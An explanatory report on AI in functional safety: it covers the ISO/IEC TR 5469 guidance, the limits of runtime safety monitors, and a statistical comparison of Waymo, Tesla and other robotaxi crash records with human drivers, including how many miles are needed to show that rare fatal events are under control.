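Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with protective equipment, such as a device that stops a factory press when a worker reaches under it. The main international guidance on AI in such equipment is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a protective device, conventional devices that guard AI-controlled machines, and AI that helps engineers design protective devices.

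A factory could use a neural network to stop a press when it detects a hand on camera. Or it could let a learned program move a robot arm and have an ordinary light beam cut the power if anyone crosses it. The second arrangement is much easier to approve because engineers already know how to test a light beam, and the test does not depend on what the robot has learned.

TR 5469 notes that established functional-safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some forbid it. Engineers can check conventional software against its specification, but a learned model's behavior comes from its training data, and if important cases are missing from those data, the model will be wrong about them. Adding more data can make things worse, because common events may outweigh rare but critical ones. For example, the data from a camera on a press might contain a million bare hands for every hand in a dark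 glove.

The report also warns that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, but Google's cooling system improved because it kept learning. Fixed limits outside the learned part reduce this conflict, because the controller can change while the limits and the equipment that enforces them stay the same. The measures in TR 5469 include a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system within safe limits, and redundancy that combines different kinds of components.

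TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes requirements for the same three uses of AI. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will apply to every kind of AI unless it states otherwise, with specific details on machine learning. The comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

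### When the guarantee fails

A monitor's guarantee is a mathematical statement about a model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine differs significantly from the model. The car that could safely travel at 20 metres per second was assumed to brake at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph. If the road is dry but the brakes take half a second to respond, it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

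An engineer can allow for both problems by using pessimistic values for braking and delay. With braking at 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the highest permitted speed at 40 metres is 16 m/s (8 metres travelled during the delay, plus 32 metres of braking). The car then has to go 20% slower on dry roads as well, unless it can detect how slippery the road is. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², even 16 m/s would be much too fast.

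The monitor also relies on its sensors. A correct calculation doesn't help if the wall is 35 metres away and the sensor reads 40, and in some accidents a protective function has acted on false data. Consistency checks catch some errors, such as a reading that jumps by 30 metres in a tenth of a second, but are less likely to catch a sensor that is always slightly wrong.

The problem is worse for rules of conduct, such as stopping for school buses, because a monitor usually needs another learned system to recognise the bus. If that system uses the same cameras and similar training data as the main controller, both may miss the same bus. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to such shared faults, which are common in learned components, and extends the Simplex idea from control to perception. Monitors therefore work better for limits on physical quantities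 than for many of the limits that matter most on public roads.

The monitor and backup can fail too. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). If the main controller, monitor and backup all run on one computer, an operating system crash may stop the backup just when it is needed. Running them on separate hardware helps but costs more.

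A monitor enforces only the limits engineers thought to give it. One that keeps a car from hitting the vehicle in front will not stop it from blocking a fire engine. Adding limits can create conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. If separate monitors guard the two limits, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. That is the right choice, but it means the boundary was not really a hard limit. A single monitor that considers both might find a way to respect both, but it would be more expensive to build and harder to verify.

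Even a flawed monitor can save many lives. Suppose that 40% of the invented machine's large events begin with a faulty sensor that its monitor also uses. Suppose too that the monitor misses all of these events but stops 90% of the rest. The yearly chance of a large event would fall from 1% to 0.46%, and the expected toll would fall from 70 deaths a year to 20 + (0.0046 × 5,000) = 43. Someone who judges by the average should still want the monitor if its false alarms cause fewer than 27 deaths a year, though anyone who wanted large events ruled out would have good reason to object.

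## Whether automated systems have fewer accidents than people

A limit that takes a machine out of service leads to more deaths only if the machine is safer than the people who would otherwise do the work. There is now a good deal of evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but nearly all of it concerns one company.

### Waymo's own figures

In the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo examined the 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of January 2025. They took the cars' crashes from reports that companies must file with federal regulators. For the human baseline, they divided the number of crashes in police records by official estimates of miles driven, for the same types of vehicle and road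 in the same places.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%). Kusano and colleagues sorted the crashes into 11 types and found none in which the cars did significantly worse than people. People who judge automation person by person and situation by situation should find this result more reassuring than the overall figure.

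The fleet has since driven several times as far. By June 2026, according to Waymo, it had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human baseline over 271.3 million miles. That works out to three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's figures to March, which include the 94% reduction that Miller cites, also work out to three, so the cars seem to have driven another 50 million miles without a serious crash. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

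Crashes that cause any injury are common enough to divide by type:

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Nearly half of the about 183 injury crashes that Waymo's cars had were front-to-rear. A car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind, so this type will probably remain the most common as the others decline.

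### An independent check

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. It then excluded incidents that took place on private property, happened while a person was driving or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, leaving 736.

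The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had covered 222 billion miles.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | All crashes | Injury crashes |
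|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | none recorded |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

The Austin result is based on too few crashes to mean much. Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate with one fewer crash and 55% above it with one more. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the baseline.

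The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco almost disappears for injury crashes. Part of the explanation may be that drivers must report damage above $300 in Arizona and above $1,000 in California, so Phoenix's human baseline probably includes more minor crashes. Injury counts depend less on such rules, and the three cities with enough miles to compare all show reductions in injury crashes of 76% to 81%.

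Waymo and human drivers also divide their miles differently among the cities, which can distort a comparison of totals, but the effect here is negligible. If people had driven Waymo's 50 million miles in the same proportions among the cities, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage and the same federal reports as Waymo's researchers, for mostly the same miles. They could therefore check the analysis, but not whether a company had hidden crashes. Cruise did not fully report its 2023 pedestrian crash. For Waymo's rate to match its baseline, however, the company would have to be hiding more than 800 injury crashes, each involving injured people, and often police officers or insurers, who could contradict it.

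### How the baseline changes the result

The 68% figure depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Companies had to report almost any contact until June 2025, when regulators raised the threshold, but human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate if Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 they were sure a person would report. They also included the "maybe" cases to be conservative.

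Towing is an unreliable test for robotaxis, though it seems more objective, because an operator may have to tow a car with a cracked sensor that a human driver would have driven home. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed.

The reported reduction in crashes depends just as much on location. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), yet the company reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because the human baselines are 6.71 and 1.95, respectively.

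Teoh and colleagues' IIHS baseline for human drivers in San Francisco is only 1.27 injury crashes, less than a fifth of Waymo's baseline. Waymo raises its figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, but without that correction it would still be about 4.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

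Waymo's choice is better in principle, since a robotaxi in the middle of San Francisco replaces somebody driving there and not in a quiet suburb. But it also requires more modelling, and the company that does the modelling benefits from a high baseline. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles can be set against each version:

| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
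|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| IIHS's, with that correction | 2.19 | 69% |
| IIHS's, as published | 1.49 | 55% |

The last row is close to a worst case for Waymo. Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that only a robotaxi company would report, while the human baseline leaves out minor injuries that drivers didn't report. The IIHS baselines also cover slightly different years and cities from Waymo's rate.

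Both comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so if each crash has one main contributor, human drivers cause about 4.06 ÷ 1.8 = 2.3 per million miles. Waymo's rate would then be 91% lower.

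A good reason not to use this more flattering figure is that outsiders judge fault from descriptions written by the companies. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this correctly in only seven. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they relied on the same kind of text.

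Counting every crash also addresses Koopman and Widen's worry that other drivers might repeatedly hit robotaxis from behind. So far, Waymo's cars have not had that problem. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although with 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

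The human average also includes drunk drivers. Even if leaving them out lowered the baseline injury rate by a factor of 1.4, as it might for deaths, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall only to 75%. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers but says nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and how many drunk in each city.

Comparisons of injuries also favor automated cars because some of them are empty, while a human-driven car always has somebody in it to get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. If all 64 crashes had led to these outcomes at the same rate as those with passengers, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers on this measure would have been 66% instead of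 75%. Jang, whose data cover several companies, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injure someone.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which makes their injury record look better, but this cannot explain most of their advantage over human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not the seat is occupied, and they deploy 95% less often in Waymo's cars (0.05 times per million miles, against 1.06 for human drivers).

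Waymo's mileage also includes trips without passengers. If 40% of its miles were empty (an invented figure), its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be 1.12 per million miles with a passenger, or 70% below the baseline. That rate is fairer for comparison with driving your own car, but too harsh on Waymo for comparison with taking a taxi, because taxis also drive empty.

### Companies without a crash rate

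Teoh and colleagues found another 70 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 50 of them involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. They could not calculate crash rates from these because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail.

Cruise said in 2023 that its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes, nearly all from that year. That is roughly eight crashes per million miles, about six times Waymo's rate and higher than the human rate in any of the four cities. The estimate is rough, and Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco itself, where people also crash more than in the wider region. Even so, it is a strong reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

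Jang compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, rather than the number, so the analysis doesn't need mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often. Without the dominant operator, the ratio is about seven to one, though from very few crashes. Single-vehicle crashes were also a much smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for people. These results suggest that other companies' cars are good at not running into things. They don't show how often the cars crash, because a car that had every type of crash five times as often would have the same mix.

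Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine reported crashes between July and November over roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. She compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes.

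That human figure seems to be the rate of crashes, not of vehicles that crash. A collision between two cars is one crash, but each driver would count it in their own record. In 2022, about 10.5 million vehicles crashed over 3.2 trillion miles of American driving, or about one every 300,000 miles. The comparison also sets every incident Tesla had to report against only those human crashes serious enough to be reported to the police.

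If all nine of Tesla's crashes would have been reported to police, its rate was 18 per million miles, about five times the human rate in Austin. If only 17% would have been, the share that IIHS found for driverless Waymo cars, the rate was about three, slightly below the human one. The actual rate is probably between the two, because regulators had already raised the reporting threshold by then. Tesla blacks out most of the details in its crash reports, so outsiders cannot use them to determine how many crashes would have been reported to police, as they did for Waymo.

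A comparison with Waymo is fairer, since both companies file the same forms. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* gives 14 Tesla crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, against one every 98,000 for Waymo. But with only 14 crashes, Tesla's underlying rate could plausibly be from 10 to 29 per million miles, and Waymo's is about 10. Five months after one crash, Tesla also changed its report from property damage only to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

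Chinese companies publish even less data that outsiders can use. Baidu, which runs one of the largest robotaxi services in China, said in 2025 that its cars had about one airbag deployment per ten million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate per million miles is 0.05 for airbags in its own cars and 0.29 for airbags in any vehicle in the crash. Baidu's rate is about three times Waymo's if it counted only airbags in its own cars, but a little over half of Waymo's if it counted airbags in any vehicle. Showing whether Baidu's cars are safer than people would also require the airbag rate for human drivers on the same Chinese streets.

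### Supervised machines and people in newer cars

Waymo's figures compare a machine driving alone with people driving whatever cars they own. Tesla's early robotaxi figures measure how a machine drove with an employee in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene.

A supervisor can make an automated car seem safer than it would be on its own. Suppose a car would crash ten times per million miles without a supervisor, but its supervisor prevents 80% of these crashes. Together they crash twice per million miles, half as often as the human drivers in the IIHS study. If the company removes the supervisor because of that record, the car will crash two and a half times as often as those drivers.

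The same applies to driver assistance that people can buy, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which require the driver to stay alert and take over when necessary. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising tires people and that many trust the technology too much. Tesla advertises a much lower rate of major collisions for its system than for human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, replies in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven. Even if that is right, the software may not have become worse, because city streets, which are harder to drive on, rose from 36% of the system's miles in October 2025 to 42% in October 2026.

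Koopman and Widen ask for a like-for-like comparison between automated cars and human drivers whose cars also have modern safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made such a comparison using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

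These figures imply that the latest cars have about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average. New equipment therefore helps, but Waymo's cars still had only a tenth as many injury claims as people driving cars with that equipment. The latest cars were from model years 2018 to 2021, so a car from 2026 might do better. Liability claims depend partly on who was to blame, so they are a useful addition to crash counts that ignore fault.

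### A randomised trial outside driving

Researchers can assign people to medical devices at random more easily than they can assign drivers to robotaxis. Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of automated insulin delivery in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019. Of the 168 participants, who had type 1 diabetes and were aged 14 to 71, 112 received a pump that adjusted the insulin dose automatically using readings from a glucose sensor. The other 56 also had a pump and a sensor but made the adjustments themselves.

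The people with automated pumps increased their time in the target range for blood sugar from 61% to 71% of the day, while the others stayed at about 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. The automated group also spent about 13 minutes less each day with blood sugar that was too low.

The trial assigned pumps at random, so there was no need to argue about whether the two groups lived in equally dangerous places or reported problems equally often. It also gave the comparison group good equipment, which makes it more like comparing Waymo with people in new cars than with drivers in general. Patients using the automated controller still had to tell it about their meals, so the trial compared a controller and its user with a well-equipped person.

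The trial also measured blood sugar control rather than accidents. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and the one case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin, was in the automated group. A trial this size can show that a controller does its ordinary work better than people, but it is far too small to compare rates of rare emergencies.

A similar trial might be possible for robotaxis. Uber's app has offered Waymo's cars alongside human drivers in Austin and Atlanta, and it could randomly assign each customer one or the other. At Waymo's reported rates, the robotaxis would have about three injury crashes in five million miles, and the human drivers would have about 19 over the same distance. A trial of that size would be enough to confirm a large difference without modeling which streets are dangerous.

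### Where the findings apply

On ordinary streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers and injure people much less often. The reduction in injury crashes is more than half even against the least favourable baseline above, and is probably between 70% and 80%. The good results for Austin and Atlanta come only from Waymo, and Atlanta's are based on about seven injury crashes. Even 271 million miles may not be enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

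None of these cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely the system drives in it. The record also combines results from every version of the software since 2020. If the latest version had doubled the injury crash rate over the last ten million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles, a change nobody would notice in the published total. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new version needs to see recent results separately, even though they are noisier.

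Freeways are missing too. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data happened on freeways, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* already provides separate human freeway baselines for urban areas in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Waymo will now take longer to gather enough miles to compare with them, because its cars cannot collect freeway miles in California while the state's ban lasts.

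## What a good record can prove about rare disasters

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, but the company still publishes no separate comparison of deaths because that is too few miles for a statistically significant result. Road deaths are rare, and the disasters that worry regulators of aircraft and reactors are much rarer. Simple algebra gives how far or how long a machine must run without such an event before its clean record is good evidence of safety.

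### The 3/n rule

Suppose an event happens r times per mile on average and is equally likely on every mile. The chance of driving n miles without it is about e^(−rn), where e is roughly 2.718. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and r = 3/n.

Statisticians divide 3 by the number of days without a breakdown to get an approximate 95% upper bound on the breakdown rate. After 300 such days, the bound is one breakdown per 100 days, though the true rate may be far lower. For more confidence, they replace the 3 with a larger number. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses factors from 2.99, for 95% confidence, to 9.21, for 99.99%.

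In the insulin trial, 112 people used automated pumps for six months, or 56 patient-years, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/56, or about five episodes per 100 patient-years. A good record proves less about the invented machine with a 1% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people. Ten years without a disaster show only that its yearly chance is below about 26% (the 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for large chances, gives 30%). It would take about 186 years without one to show that the chance is below 1.6%, the point at which the machine no longer saves lives on average.

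### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

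Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show that their rate is below a limit. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about four million miles without a reported injury. Measuring a death rate is much harder than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

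They had a test fleet in mind, but Waymo has since driven that distance with paying passengers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that it adds about 50 million miles a quarter, and Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) reports that it had passed 300 million by late October. The human baseline is also slightly easier to beat now. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough, but Waymo's miles have included deaths.

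### Three fatal crashes

In January 2025, an SUV traveling at high speed in San Francisco hit a car behind an empty Waymo that was waiting at a red light. The resulting six-car pileup killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and fell into the road, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man, who then fell against a Waymo in the opposite lane. The company told CBS News that the Waymo had already slowed to about 5 mph (*Man dies after being hit by car*). The death count may rise, because a November 2026 crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo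 cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

Each death increases the distance a fleet must cover to show that its rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Deaths so far | Number that replaces the 3 | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

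The table counts the whole San Francisco death against Waymo, which is unfair because its car was one of six involved. As with other crashes, it is fairer to count the vehicles in fatal crashes. Roughly 60,000 vehicles were in fatal American crashes in 2022, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 per 100 million miles.

Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles counted here. This excludes the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city that the mileage total leaves out. Human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over that distance, but an equally dangerous fleet would have an 11% chance of being in two or fewer. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the record is consistent with Waymo's cars being either much safer than human drivers or slightly more dangerous.

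Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). If only crashes that its cars caused count, Waymo has none, and its upper bound falls to 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human baseline must then also count only crashes that drivers caused. The United States had about 39,000 fatal crashes in 2022, and if one driver was mainly to blame for each, drivers caused about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's bound would be just below that rate, which is a national figure that includes freeways and country roads.

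Counting by fault also hides some kinds of bad driving. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported that after a chain collision in August 2026, two drivers said a Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. The citation was probably right, but a pattern of such crashes would count against a fleet on Koopman and Widen's criteria, regardless of legal fault. Anyone who wants to count by fault should also say so before seeing the results.

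### A billion hours

Showing that aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours has been met would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours. A fleet of 10,000 passenger aircraft, each carrying people for 3,000 hours a year, would need a century.

The NRC's benchmark for damage to a nuclear reactor's core is one event per 10,000 reactor-years. Showing with 95% confidence that a design meets it would take 30,000 reactor-years of operation without core damage. The world's roughly 440 reactors could supply that in 68 years if they all had the same design. The first ten reactors of a new design would take 3,000 years.

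For hardware, engineers can often avoid a long test by testing the parts separately. If two valves each stick once in 10,000 attempts and fail independently, both will stick on the same attempt once in 100 million. Testing each valve takes about 30,000 attempts, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nothing similar works for software. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years to reach three billion hours. Programmers can't extrapolate from the drop in failures as they fix bugs, because once a program is good, its next failures are too far apart to reveal a trend. A designer also can't install two separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. In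 a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program did so far more often than chance would predict. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failing. On their calculation, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

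t ÷ (t + s).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without one. Its chance of running a billion more is about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers have other evidence, such as good working practices and experience with similar programs, but thought that all of it together was far from enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

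Aviation authorities largely accept this. They require more rigorous development and checking of flight software when an error would have more serious consequences, and they don't ask manufacturers to give a probability for errors.

### How a record loses its value

The calculation holds only if the danger stays the same throughout the record, but driverless cars often get new software. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even without a fatal crash, the upper bound on that version's fatal crash rate would be six per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate. To show that each version was no worse than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive more than three times as much.

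Injury crashes are common enough to measure for each software version. At Waymo's present rate, its cars would have about 34 in 50 million miles, compared with 189 for human drivers. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the count would rise to about 67, an increase that would be easy to detect if the company published results for each version separately.

An update meant to remove a danger can also fail. Waymo said that its fix to keep its vehicles from passing stopped school buses was fully in place by 17 November 2025. In November 2026 federal regulators opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the injury record could not show whether the fix had worked.

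A safety record from one place is also weaker evidence about another. Waymo's results for ordinary crashes have held up in new places so far. According to Waymo, it had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. By June 2026 it had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. London and Tokyo, where Waymo also plans to operate, are a bigger change because people there drive on the left.

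Freeways were also a new operating domain. Waymo pointed out that its cars had driven themselves on freeways for years, though passengers had been able to ride in them there for only about a year. That experience did not prevent the construction-zone incidents in California. After the state's ban, the company suspended freeway trips in every American city as a precaution (dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026)), so it no longer collects evidence from passenger service on whether its cars have improved on freeways.

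Traffic can change even if the city and the software do not. Other drivers may learn that a robotaxi always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The way the cars are used also changes. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If that share grows, injuries per mile may fall even if the cars drive no better.

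Selective reporting can make lucky companies look safe. If 20 companies each drove 100 million miles with cars exactly as deadly as the average American driver, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about seven would have no deaths by luck alone. If only those seven published their figures, the public would see seven perfect records. Companies don't have to report their mileage, so one with a bad record can stay silent. This is less of a worry for Waymo, which publishes its figures steadily.

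### Evidence from smaller accidents

Since disasters are too rare to count, safety engineers often count lesser events instead. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one serious-injury crash for every 18 injury crashes. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 183 or so injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but it has had three. The estimate was the right order of magnitude but more than three times too high, partly because so many of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions.

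The error was in Waymo's favour, but it could go the other way for another machine. Predicting deaths from injuries means assuming that a machine's severe crashes are worse versions of its minor ones. A car that almost never scrapes a bumper but sometimes fails to see a lorry would have few minor crashes and a high proportion of deadly ones.

Violations and near misses can give warning even earlier. Each time a car passes a stopped bus, a child might have been crossing, and regulators can count these violations without waiting for an injury. To turn the count into a death rate, they would also need to know how often a child is there and whether the car would brake in time. Even without those figures, they can use the count to tell whether a fix has worked. Near misses are less useful for a danger that has no milder form, such as a fault that stops a whole fleet at once.

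### Simulation

A simulator can make dangerous situations common. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles of real driving. A simulator could make this happen every 100 miles and count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. If the car hits the child one time in 500, the simulator will record a crash about every 50,000 simulated miles, equivalent to one per 50 million miles on the road. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues developed a more sophisticated version of this method in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), in which other simulated road users learn to create difficult situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), draw on that work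 to propose tests for cars before they enter service in large numbers.

A crash rate estimated by simulation depends on the figures put into it. If children run into the road three times as often as the simulation assumes, the true rate of such crashes is three times as high, and more simulated driving will not correct the error. Simulation is therefore better at rejecting a bad car than at approving a good one. A car that keeps hitting simulated children has clearly failed, but one that never does may still meet something on the road that the programmers didn't include.

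Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of a driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids human mistakes. But the test can't show whether the software would cause crashes that only a machine would have, because it includes only crashes that people had.

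### Prior knowledge

The 3/n rule ignores everything an engineer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets her include it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is 0.1 per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it is 3. The good car has a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and the bad one only 5%. After such a drive, the chance that she has the bad car falls from 10% to

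(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.6%.

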